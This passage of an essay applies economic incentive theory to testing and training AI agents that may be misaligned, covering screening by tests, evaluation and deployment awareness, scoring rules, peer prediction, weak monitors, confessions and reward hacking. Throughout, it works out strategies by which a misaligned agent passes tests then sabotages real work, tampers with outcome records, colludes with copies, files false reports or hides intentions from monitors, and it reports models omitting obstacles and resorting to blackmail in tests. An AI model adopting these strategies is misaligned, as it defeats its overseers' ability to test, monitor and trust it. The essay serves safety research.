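If R is greater than 1/G, demanding perfection is a mistake. Suppose G is 1 and R is 3. A misaligned agent is then willing to behave well up to 75% of the time, and the principal benefits from releasing it if it behaves well more than 50% of the time. She can run many tests and set the pass mark just under 75%. The misaligned agent behaves just well enough to pass, and releasing it is worth about 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 to her. With even odds of misalignment, her average payoff is 0.75, compared with 0.5 if she could identify and reject every misaligned agent.

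This is poor advice where a bad action could be disastrous. If the bad action would do a thousand times as much harm as a good action does good, G is 0.001, and disciplining beats screening only if R is above 1,000.

The payoffs also describe the worst case, in which the misaligned agent would rather never be released than behave well after release. If the agent is less hostile, the principal may not need to screen at all. Suppose it gains 1 from behaving well in real use and 10 from misbehaving. With nine or more tests, its best choice is to behave well every time. The principal never finds out that the agent is misaligned, but that doesn't matter as long as the agent can't tell when the tests are over.

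### What survives without commitment

The principal does not need to commit to the screening rule in advance. She would follow it anyway, because she does not want to release the agent after a failed test and does want to release it after enough passes.

The extra gain from disciplining depends on commitment. In the example with G at 1 and R at 3, if a misaligned agent behaved well 75% of the time, the principal would want to release it whatever its results, and an agent that foresaw this would have no reason to behave well. Without commitment, the misaligned agent ends up behaving well exactly half the time, so it is worth nothing to the principal. Requiring a perfect record on two tests is enough to produce this, since 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The principal's average payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.5, the same as under perfect screening.

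The principal could also leave the agent's memory intact and hide the number of tests. Suppose she draws a number from 0 to 99, each equally likely, and releases the agent if it passes that many tests. A misaligned agent does best to misbehave immediately, in case there are no tests, so she releases it only if she drew zero, which has a 1% chance.

But a principal who draws a zero has to release a system she has never tested, and she would much rather test it first. As with random audits, the scheme works only if she can commit to it in advance. Chen and colleagues prove that, in their model, a principal who cannot commit and whose agent remembers its tests does no better than if she had decided on her prior beliefs alone. Erasing the agent's memory is therefore much more valuable to a principal who cannot reliably commit. Erasure is harder to arrange when the agent keeps notes from one job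 to the next, because its tests would need to come with a convincing set of notes.

### A thousand clean tests

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a coding assistant. A company runs it on 1,000 tests and releases it only if none of its code contains a deliberate security vulnerability. Customers will then use it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned.

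How much 1,000 clean tests should reassure the company depends on what it assumes a misaligned assistant would do:

| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Vulnerabilities after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotages a fixed 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Can't recognise tests and chooses its best rate of sabotage | 37% | 27% | 10 |

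With the fixed rate, a clean record lowers the odds of misalignment to below 1 in 20,000. If the assistant recognises tests, the same record does not change the odds.

The 37% in the last row depends on the further assumption that a misaligned assistant loses nothing by writing secure code after release. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, R is then infinite and R/(R + 1) is 1. The assistant's chance of passing N tests is (N/(N + 1))ᴺ, which is 50% for one test and never falls below about 37%. Going from 100 tests to 1,000 catches almost no more misaligned assistants, but it reduces the rate of sabotage among those that pass from about 1 task in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

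Ten vulnerabilities may still be too many. In the model, all 10,000 uses are alike. A real assistant would know more about some jobs than others, and could sabotage only its work for a bank or a government office.

All these figures assume that the company recognises a vulnerability when it sees one. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that can do subtler harm with no risk of detection. Such an assistant never complies, because hidden harm is always worth more to it than complying. If an open act of sabotage is worth 1 to the assistant and a hidden one is worth more than 1/1,001, its best response to 1,000 tests is to do hidden harm every time, and it passes them all. A long series of tests can therefore lead the assistant to switch from rare sabotage that might be noticed to constant sabotage that goes unnoticed.

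### When the agent gets hints

It is hard to make tests indistinguishable from real use, so Chen and colleagues let the agent see a hint on each occasion about whether it is in a test. They prove that, with enough tests, the principal can still screen out misaligned agents almost perfectly, provided every hint the agent might see in real use also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. This works because a misaligned agent can gain from release only by misbehaving after some hint, and that hint will eventually appear in a test.

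The number of tests needed can be large. The table gives the chance that a misaligned agent with R = 1 passes every test. A 90% accurate hint makes 90% of tests look like tests and 90% of real uses look real.

| Number of tests | No hints | Hints 90% accurate | Hints 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 37% |
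| 1,000 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.2% |

More tests do not help if real use sometimes contains a sign that could never appear in a test, because an agent can behave well until it sees the sign. Chen and colleagues' formulas imply that, with enough tests, a misaligned agent follows this plan whenever more than 1/(R + 1) of real uses contain such a sign. The threshold is half of real uses if R is 1 and a tenth if R is 9.

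For the coding assistant, R is infinite, so sabotage is worthwhile if it can recognize any share of its real jobs as real. Suppose it can recognize 1% of them, and can never tell that a test is a test. Its best plan is to pass all 1,000 tests and then sabotage the roughly 100 jobs it knows are real, and this would still be its best plan if there were another 1,000 tests.

Signs that appear only in tests do less damage than signs that appear only in real use. An agent that sees a test-only sign behaves well, but the absence of one doesn't prove that it is in real use, so it still takes a risk whenever it misbehaves. *The Argument*, an online essay from the research programme that produced the coding example, distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from deployment awareness, the ability to recognise a real situation in which actions have consequences. It treats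 deployment awareness as the greater threat, and the mathematics supports that. Removing every flaw from the tests is not enough if real use has features that the tests lack. For example, if an agent has internet access only in real use, it can be certain that the work is real whenever it has access.

### What a convincing test costs

Chen and colleagues' theorem suggests that a developer may need only a few tests if they are good enough. When R is 1, five tests that perfectly imitate real use screen better than twenty that the agent can recognise 90% of the time. Most of the expense is therefore in making each test convincing.

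The cost of building a test that the agent cannot tell from real use depends on the task. *The Argument* calls the degree to which a task involves an agent in the details of its surroundings "entanglement". Recommending a holiday involves few details, while helping to develop the next generation of AI involves a company's code, data, computers, colleagues and recent decisions. The agent needs these details to do the work, and it can also use them to tell that the work is real. A developer who withholds them makes the agent less useful, and one who invents them has to keep them consistent with each other and with everything the agent already knows. The number of pairs of details that might conflict rises from 45 with 10 details to 4,950 with 100.

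Suppose each invented detail has an independent 1% chance of containing a slip that the agent would notice, and that real situations contain no such slips. The effect of longer tasks is then severe:

| Details the agent checks | Staged tasks with no visible slip | Tests needed, on average, for one convincing test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 152 |

The last column gives the cost to the evaluator and also shows what the agent can infer. If the agent initially thought a test and real use equally likely, then after checking 500 details and finding no flaws, it should think the situation about 152 times as likely to be real as staged. An agent that can notice flaws in tests can therefore also learn to recognise real use. It may not need to look for flaws if it can see that staging the situation would have cost more than any evaluator was likely to spend.

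*The Argument* presents the underlying claim, that a consistent fake is harder to build than to expose, as a conjecture. It suggests that a generator would refute the claim if it produced realistic tasks at reasonable cost and fooled the best AI detectors. This seems the right test, and the outcome is not obvious, because AI systems that get better at spotting fakes may also get better at building them. If such a generator cut the rate of slips from 1% to 0.01%, about 95% of staged tasks would contain no visible slip even at 500 details, which is much better for the evaluator than the figures above.

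The same essay points out a recurring problem. Descriptions of tests, and often the tests themselves, end up on the internet and then in the data developers use to train later models. This year's model may therefore recognize a test that was convincing last year. Keeping tests secret would slow this down, but then outsiders could not check the developer's work.

An easier approach is to reuse real work. A company that uses an AI agent every day has thousands of real tasks, along with the environments they were done in, and can replay them with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour from a simulation of this kind, built from the company's internal traffic in Codex, its coding agent. Someone still has to disconnect the replay from the outside world. If the task was to repair a program last month, the shared code may already contain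 the repair, and the agent may notice. Replays also cover only what people have already asked agents to do, so they leave out the rare opportunities a patient misaligned agent would wait for.

Another remedy suggested by the theory is to make real use look more like a test. If a developer can't stage live internet access convincingly, she can withhold it from the released system too, or grant it so rarely that the agent learns little from having it. This meets Chen and colleagues' condition on hints but makes the product less useful. It also requires commitment, since the developer will be under pressure to give the system whatever it asks for once customers depend on it.

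Chen and colleagues say their scheme works only if someone can simulate the task and judge the result, and if the agent's choice matters only in real use. Few tasks clearly meet all three conditions. For example, a proof of a mathematical conjecture is fairly easy to check, but a correct proof is just as valuable if the agent writes it during a test. A misaligned agent that wanted to withhold the proof would therefore have reason to withhold it in tests too. Chen and colleagues add that repeatedly running a system with an altered memory may be unethical if such systems have welfare.

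*The Argument* places more hope in tests that the agent wants to pass honestly. Most tests of people work because the candidate, such as a job applicant or a manufacturer seeking a safety certificate, gains from a reliable result. An AI system that wanted its developers' trust could limit what it looks at and make its reasoning easy to follow, which would make it easier to test. The essay concedes that a system might only appear to cooperate. A developer who disguises tests may also find it harder to get cooperation, because she is asking the system to be open while deceiving it about its situation.

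### How often current models notice

Nolan (October 2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. In one exchange, the model told researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening".

Later models have continued in this direction. The news outlet Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra already recognised many tests, sometimes without saying so, and expects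 that its successors will always recognise them without a change of course.

Suppose the model uses a figure like 41.1% for the share of tests that a misaligned agent with R at 1 recognises. Suppose also that the agent never mistakes real use for a test and never sees a sign that it is in real use. Its chance of passing five tests then rises from 1.3% to 7%, an increase that a few more tests would offset. If it recognised 90% of tests, the chance would be 59%.

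But the measurement does not show that the model can tell tests from real use. An evaluator also needs to know how often the model suspects a test during real use. If it did so in 41% of real conversations as well, its suspicions would not help it distinguish the two. The figure could also be too low, because written reasoning includes only the suspicions that a model writes down, and GPT-6.2 Astra's improved ability to evade monitors makes such reasoning less reliable evidence. Neither figure measures deployment awareness, which matters more.

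A model may also recognise a test without acting on it. *The Argument* credits Tomáš Gavenčiak with separating three questions: whether the model contains the relevant information, whether it can use that information in the normal course of a task, and whether its behaviour changes as a result. A test is misleading only if the behaviour changes. An evaluator could check for such a change by giving a model the same tasks with and without features that suggest a test, and comparing how often it misbehaves.

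Such a comparison would help interpret results like one that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The drop could mean that the newer model behaves better or that it is better at recognising the test. Recognising 41% of the cases would not explain a zero, because a misaligned model would still have had an incentive to go beyond its target in the other 59%. To score zero, it would have had to recognise nearly all the cases, mostly without saying so, or behave well for some other reason.

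Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should interpret that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. In the coding example, a company cannot tell from a clean record which row of the table it is in.

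## Rewarding reports by later outcomes and by other agents' reports

A developer who can't stage a convincing test can ask the agent for a forecast about its real work and wait for the result. Suppose a coding agent states the probability, r, that its repair will still work in a month. A proper scoring rule is a reward for such forecasts under which stating one's true belief maximises the expected reward. The best known is the quadratic score, or Brier score, which pays

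1 − (r − ω)²,

where ω is 1 if the repair still works and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that believes the probability is p expects

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when r = p. An agent that believes 0.7 therefore expects 0.79 from reporting 0.7 and 0.75 from reporting 0.9.

In effect, the score creates a falsification cost of m² for exaggerating by m, which is the earlier cost γm²/2 with γ = 2. Here the principal chooses γ herself and can raise it by scaling up the score.

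### When approval depends on the forecast

The score keeps the agent honest only if the agent has no other interest in what it reports. Suppose the developer lets the agent install its repair without review whenever it reports at least 0.9. An agent whose true estimate is 0.7 lowers its expected score by 0.04 if it reports 0.9, so it will exaggerate if approval is worth more than 0.04 to it. If its true estimate is 0.85, it will exaggerate if approval is worth more than 0.0025.

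Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove a general result based on this conflict in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. If some tasks are beyond what an agent can reliably do, the agent cannot always do all three of the following: choose the most useful action, report its exact chance of success, and act without being refused permission.

That theorem is close to a truism. If the most useful action has a 70% chance of success, the honest report is 0.7, and a gate set at 0.9 blocks the action whatever the agent's incentives are. The agent then falls short of full autonomy because the gate is working as intended.

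Their result about exaggeration is more substantial, but it assumes that approval never hurts the agent, however likely the approved action is to fail. Suppose instead that approval is worth 0.1 to the agent, and the developer applies a penalty of 1 for each approved repair that fails. An agent that believes its repair has a 0.7 chance of working expects to lose 0.3 from the penalty, so it no longer wants approval. An agent that believes the chance is 0.95 expects to lose only 0.05, so it still does. The break-even point is 0.9, the same as the approval threshold, so honesty is the best choice for every agent. For a threshold t and an approval value v, the right penalty is v/(1 − t).

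This doesn't contradict their proof, which covers only bonuses that depend on the report alone. The charge also depends on the outcome. Lovén and colleagues treat the stake as part of the agent's own payoff, and their principal can change only the approval rule. A developer who sets training rewards can add the charge, but she needs a good estimate of v. If the charge is too large, agents whose confidence is slightly above 0.9 will understate it to avoid approval.

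Without such a charge, the principal can still make good decisions by raising the threshold, as in the emissions test. If she wants to approve agents whose belief is at least 0.7, and approval is worth 0.04 to them, she can set the threshold at 0.9. Lovén and colleagues prove that this achieves the first-best outcome as long as the value of approval is small enough. In this example the limit is 0.09. If approval is worth more than that, some agents whose belief is below 0.7 would claim certainty to get it.

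Their experiment used the language model Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 tasks. For each task, they generated up to 32 answers and picked the one with the highest total of a quadratic score and a bonus for confidence above a threshold. The largest bonus raised the average squared error by 41% compared with no bonus. With the threshold at 0.7, the chosen answer's confidence fell between 0.7 and 0.8 on 66% of hard tasks, compared with 19% when only one answer was available. But the model never responded to the bonus, because the researchers used a formula to choose the answers and calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to its own words. The experiment therefore shows which answers such a reward would favour, but not whether a model trained on it would learn to exaggerate.

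A developer can also compare an agent's forecasts with its record. If an agent claims a 90% chance of success but succeeds 70% of the time, she can detect the overstatement within a few dozen cases, but she needs about two thousand if it succeeds 88% of the time.

### Making the forecast come true

The quadratic score also relies on the agent being unable to affect the outcome or the record of it. An agent that can force the result can forecast it with certainty and receive 1, instead of the 0.79 it expects from an honest forecast, so it gains by forcing the result if the cost of doing so is less than 0.21. In general, the cost must be less than p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent is least certain.

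If the agent can wait for the result before deciding whether to alter the record, the limit is much higher. It forecasts success and tampers only in the 30% of cases where the repair fails. Its expected cost is then 0.3 times the cost of tampering, so the plan is worthwhile for the agent as long as tampering costs less than 0.7.

Because the score rewards accurate forecasts, the agent can also earn just as much by forecasting that the repair will fail and then breaking the program. This is usually easier than making the repair succeed.

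Raising the stakes therefore discourages exaggeration but gives the agent more reason to force the result. If the developer multiplies the score by ten, approval has to be worth 0.4 before the agent exaggerates from 0.7 to 0.9, but the agent now gains from forcing the result whenever its disutility from doing so is below 2.1. She can safely raise the stakes only if she prevents the agent from altering the outcome or its record.

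### Scoring one report against another

Often the principal never learns the truth, or learns it too late to reward anyone. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, replaces the missing outcome with another agent's report. The principal uses each agent's report to predict what the others will report, and scores the agent on how accurate that prediction is.

An example from Bergemann and colleagues, retold as a code review, shows how this works. Two AI reviewers examine a program. Half of all programs are sound, and neither reviewer finds a fault. In the other half, exactly one reviewer finds the fault, and it is equally likely to be either. A reviewer that finds nothing should think there is a 2/3 chance that the other found nothing too. A reviewer that finds a fault can be sure that the other found nothing. A version of the quadratic score then gives these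 rewards:

| Reviewer's report | Other reviewer reports no fault | Other reviewer reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Fault | 1.00 | −1.00 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer that found no fault has an expected score of 0.56 if it says so and 0.33 if it invents one. A reviewer that found a fault gets 1.00 for reporting it and 0.78 for hiding it. Honest reporting scores about 0.22 higher in both cases, although the score doesn't simply reward agreement.

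Now suppose each reviewer gains 1 from approving the program, while the principal wants both reviewers to approve only if neither found a fault. A reviewer that hid a fault would gain 1 from the approval and lose 0.22 from its score. The principal can fix this by multiplying the scores by anything above 4.5, or by subtracting the gain from the reward, as Bergemann and colleagues do. She must also be able to impose an unlimited penalty on any reviewer that disobeys the instruction based on the reports.

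They prove that a scheme of this kind can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of, provided there are at least two agents and each of an agent's possible types has different beliefs about the others. The beliefs need only differ slightly, but the scores may then have to be very large. If one type gives another agent's report a 70% chance and a second type gives it 71%, reporting honestly raises the original score by 0.0002. To outweigh a gain of 1 from lying, the principal would have to multiply the score by 5,000.

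Bergemann and colleagues relate this result to Crémer and McLean (1988), who studied auctions in which the bidders' private valuations are correlated. The auctioneer can require each bidder to accept a side bet on the other bids, whose terms depend on the bidder's own bid. Honest bidders break even on the bet on average and dishonest ones lose heavily, so the auctioneer can charge the winner the full value of the object and leave nobody an information rent. For every honest bidder to break even, it is not enough that bidders with different valuations hold different beliefs about the other bids. An AI developer doesn't need honest agents to break even, because she loses nothing by giving them surplus reward.

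Peer scoring can reveal aims that rewards could not elicit from one agent alone, if agents with different aims also have different beliefs about the others. But the theorem requires that rewards be free and unlimited, and that the principal observe every action exactly and know what each type believes. It also shows only that honesty is one equilibrium, and there may be others. In the code review, for example, one reviewer could always report a fault and the other never report one, and neither would gain by changing its reports.

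### How copies of one model fare

Two copies of a model may notice different things in a program, but they follow the same policy. If training improves that policy according to the copies' average score, honest reporting scores 0.67 per review, while never reporting a fault scores 0.78. A lone reviewer could raise its score by deviating from silence and reporting a fault, but copies that share a policy deviate together, and each then gets −1. Multiplying all the scores by some factor multiplies the advantage of silence by the same factor.

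The principal could give each copy an extra 1 whenever the other reports a fault. Neither copy can affect its own bonus, so a lone reviewer's incentives don't change, but honesty now earns 0.92 while silence still earns 0.78. With a bonus of 4, the copies would earn more by reporting a fault in every program. Even a bonus of 1 fails if the copies can take different roles, because one can always report a fault while the other stays silent, which earns them an average of 1.06.

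Questions about aims are harder still. Suppose that either all copies are aligned or all are misaligned, and that each copy knows which. Aligned copies are then certain that the others are aligned, and misaligned copies are certain that the others are misaligned. A copy scores 1 if its report matches the others' and −1 if it doesn't. Copies that all tell the truth score 1, but so do misaligned copies that all claim to be aligned. The copies' similarity makes one copy's report informative about another, but it also makes it easy for them all to tell the same lie.

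### Experiments with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction without assuming that the principal knows the agents' beliefs. A separate language model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer it reads receives the logarithm of the ratio of the second estimate to the first. If the estimate rises from 10% to 40%, for example, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.4. They prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives participants a higher reward. If starting beliefs differ, this is still approximately true when the pool of participants and experts is large and varied.

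In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers and then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the model's. It also worked better than retraining on the ratings of a conventional AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues also ran an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model on the same questions. Depending on the models involved, the honest copy got the higher peer prediction score on 44% to 81% of questions, where chance would give 50%. They conclude that the method resists deception better when the participants are much stronger than the expert. They explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it depends more on whether the answer it reads is honest. These results don't clearly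 show this, because the honest copy won 74% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert and 73% with a half-billion-parameter one, averaged over six participant models.

The method also works much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a model's average peer score and its accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction rewards agents for reporting what they believe, so even in theory it can't correct a mistake they all share.

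The paper leaves collusion largely open but reports a small test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With an expert of similar size, honest copies scored higher than deceptive ones when one of the four was deceptive, and lower when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. A developer who trains every copy on the same reward can't count on an honest majority, because the copies will tend to change together.

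### Agents with opposing interests

Agents are less likely to collude if they want different things. Bergemann and colleagues consider two agents that both know the right action, θ, but have opposite biases. Suppose θ is the right amount to spend on a repair, and one agent prefers to spend 0.3 more than θ and the other 0.3 less. Without a fine, each chooses the amount it prefers. If the principal fines each agent 4.5 times the square of the difference between their choices, one chooses 0.03 above θ and the other 0.03 below. A steeper fine can bring both choices as close to θ as the principal likes.

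In the general version by Bergemann and colleagues, the principal doesn't know either agent's bias, but she knows a formula for calculating one from the other, and the two biases always point in opposite directions. She infers both biases from the gap between the agents' actions and adjusts the rewards to cancel them. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to design the rewards without such a formula. If both agents in the repair example were copies that prefer to overspend by 0.3, both would overspend by that amount, and the fine would be zero.

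Opposing interests can also give agents a reason to lie about each other. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let AI agents compete in simulations of social media marketing, chatbot services and fishing, and report one another for breaking rules. Any report removed its target from the competition. Half the agents were models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code. These models filed false reports against rivals, although nobody had trained them to abuse the reporting system. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones.

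In the fishing simulation, most of the bad agents' reports were accurate. Overfishing hurts every competitor, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the worst offenders. Ye and Steinhardt got better results by tracking each agent's reliability over time and penalising repeated false reports more heavily. Their best system removed half as many good agents as the original while catching bad agents at the same rate.

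### A weak monitor that sets the rewards

A principal who can't judge a strong agent herself might let a weaker AI system, the monitor, do it. In another model from Bergemann and colleagues, the strong agent sees θ and prefers θ + b, as in their sandbagging example. The monitor can't see θ but knows b exactly, and its own bias, w, makes it prefer θ + w. The table shows the principal's expected loss, the average squared distance from θ, when w is 0.1.

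| What the monitor can do | Strong agent has a bias of 0.3 | Strong agent is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent or impose an action of 1/2 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Choose which actions to permit | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Choose any reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that can choose any reward makes the agent do what the monitor wants. This helps the principal if the agent is badly biased and hurts her if it isn't. If the agent's bias is either 0.3 or zero, she should give the monitor control of the rewards only when the chance that the agent is biased is above about 12%. Below about 9%, she should let the monitor only approve or reject.

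The principal can do better still by giving the monitor a limited menu of rewards. Each reward cancels one level of bias but leads an agent with any other bias to take an extreme action. Suppose b is 0.3. The monitor would like to choose the reward for a bias of 0.2, which would leave the agent spending 0.1 too much, as the monitor prefers. But the agent would then spend 1.6 in the tenth of cases where θ is highest, raising the monitor's expected loss from 0.010 to 0.030. The monitor therefore chooses the reward for a bias of 0.3, and the agent does exactly what the principal wants. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the menu works even if the principal doesn't know w, as long as she knows a limit on its size.

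The same problem arises if an unbiased monitor makes a mistake. If it underestimated b by 0.1, the principal would lose 0.051 with this menu, compared with 0.010 if the rewards didn't tempt the agent into extreme actions. The monitor therefore has to measure the strong agent's bias very accurately. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that it could do this by reading the agent's written reasoning. But rewards that depend on what the monitor reads may teach the agent to hide its intentions, as the penalties in Baker and colleagues' experiments did.

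### Rewarding confessions

Lovén and colleagues also suggest taking the forecast from a separate critic that knows what the agent knows but gains nothing from approval. OpenAI has tried a similar separation within a single model. *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to follow its main answer with a second output that reports any misbehaviour. Training rewards this confession for honesty alone, so honestly admitting to hacking a test or sandbagging increases the model's reward. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the OpenAI researchers compare the method to a tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so and still keep what it earned by misbehaving.

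The audit condition helps explain why this could work. If a confession can't reduce the reward for the main answer, hiding misbehaviour doesn't increase the model's reward, so any chance of detection is enough to deter a false denial. The grader still has to catch some false denials, because if it can't tell them from true ones, the model has no incentive to report truthfully.

An honest admission must also not earn a higher reward than an honest statement that nothing went wrong, or the model could gain by misbehaving and then confessing. Confessions do little to deter misbehaviour directly, because the model keeps whatever reward it gained by misbehaving, but they show the developer where to look. If she later retrains or restricts models because of what they confess, any model that responds to those consequences again has a reason to hide misbehaviour.

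### Leaving things out

An agent can also mislead its principal by leaving out information. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Scoring an agent on the accuracy of its statements won't penalise these omissions.

OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex. Similarly, models in Ghosh's experiments disclosed their cheats once they had to write a report. However, an instruction doesn't give the model an incentive to comply, and a developer can ask only about problems she has thought of.

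Peer prediction might help with some of the other cases, because it rewards informative reports as well as honest ones. When two agents attempt the same job and one is likely to mention the missing file, the other scores higher if it mentions the file too. But if both are copies of a model that usually omits such details, a report that mentions the file predicts the other copy's report less well, and may score lower than one that leaves it out.

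## How reward in training differs from pay

An employee who hears about a bonus can compare it with the extra work and decide whether to try for it. Training can change a language model's behavior even if the model has no information about the reward. The model produces a batch of answers, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model can therefore learn to falsify without deciding to, and a rule that makes honesty the best choice for someone who understands it can fail in training.

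### How faking spreads without a motive

Suppose honest work earns 0.5 on average and faking earns 0.6, and each behaviour grows in proportion to its reward. Every round then multiplies the ratio of faking to honest work by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If faking starts at 1 in 1,000, it reaches half of all behaviour after

ln 999 / ln 1.2 ≈ 38 rounds,

and 99% after 64. The calculation doesn't assume that the system wants reward or knows about the grader.

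*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that changes like this follow the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In one training step, the average level of any fixed trait of an answer changes by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which that step multiplies the answer's probability. In the example, the share of faking rises by 0.02 percentage points in the first round and by 4.5 points per round once it reaches half. An evaluator who samples a few hundred answers early on would probably see nothing wrong.

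In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer attached to each question. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, five of nine runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. They call this hitchhiking, because the suggestions are not part of the reward rule. But copying suggestions that are right 75% of the time earns an average reward of 0.75, which is more than a model that can't yet do the arithmetic would get by working out its own answers. Models trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, so copying was a bad long-term strategy. A far-sighted employee would have learned arithmetic, but training compared copying only with the work the model could do at the time.

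In the example, a trick cannot become more common if the system never tries it, however much reward it would receive. The difficulty of discovering a trick is therefore part of the falsification cost. If a trick turns up once in a million attempts, a training run of 100,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of finding it. Unlike the cost γ, which applies to every lie, this difficulty mostly disappears after the first few successes. It probably also decreases as models become more capable and think of more tricks.

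How well the initial rarity of faking protects the developer depends on the training method. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) derives a growth rule much like the one above, in which policies with above-average reward become more common and the others less common. Under proportional growth, cutting the initial share of faking from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million only doubles the time before faking becomes common, from 38 rounds to 76. The simplest policy-gradient methods adjust a behaviour according to both how often the model tries it and how well it scores, so the same cut makes that time about a thousand times as long.

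Neither calculation accounts for generalisation. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes models that learned, in a game, when to give up on a familiar key and use a hammer. When the hammer was too rare in their earlier training data, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened the old habit. But in one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. A developer who removes a trick from one environment may therefore still see it appear there if the model has learned something similar elsewhere.

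Training can corrupt an auditor in the same way. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Under their first two reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including target models without such behaviour, which kept false alarms rare.

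### What happens to the usual assumptions

An employer has to offer a job that the employee will accept. A model can't refuse to be trained, and its reward costs the developer nothing. The developer can therefore set the reward equal to the full value of the model's work without charging the model a fee for the job, but still has to measure that value.

Training rewards cost no money, but they may still be limited, whereas some of Bergemann and colleagues' theorems assume unlimited rewards. Soubki and colleagues trained with GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each prompt and expresses each reward as a number of standard deviations from the group's average. Suppose seven of eight answers earn 1 and an audit finds cheating in the eighth. A penalty of 9 and a penalty of 99 both put that answer 2.65 standard deviations below the average. If the other seven rewards differ, a larger penalty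 also shrinks the differences between them after this rescaling, so the model learns less about the task.

Becker's advice to combine rare audits with huge penalties has another weakness in training. If the model fakes 50 times and the developer audits 1% of cases, she has a 60% chance of catching none of the fakes. An employee who has read the rules might still fear the penalty, but a model that learns only from the rewards it receives would learn to fake. If she audits 10% of cases, the chance that all 50 fakes go undetected falls to 0.5%. For a system that learns by selection, the developer should prefer frequent audits with moderate penalties, even where the two schemes deter a calculating agent equally well.

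Economists usually take an agent's preferences as given. An AI developer partly creates her agent's preferences, but she can't simply choose them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that removing bad examples from the training data of Google's Gemini often failed to remove the bad behaviour. For example, deleting a small set of prompts didn't stop the model from resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario, but having a different model write the answers to those prompts did.

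Reward also usually stops when training ends, whereas an employee is paid for as long as he has the job, so changing his bonus can change what he does next week. A released model with fixed weights keeps the habits it learned in training, whatever their consequences, unless one of those habits is to predict consequences and act on them.

### Whether training produces reward-seekers

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. In one video-game experiment, a boat spun in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A coding model seeks reward without hacking it if it considers hard-coding the tests but refrains because a grader would probably catch it. The economics of deterrence describes the coding model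 well but barely applies to the boat.

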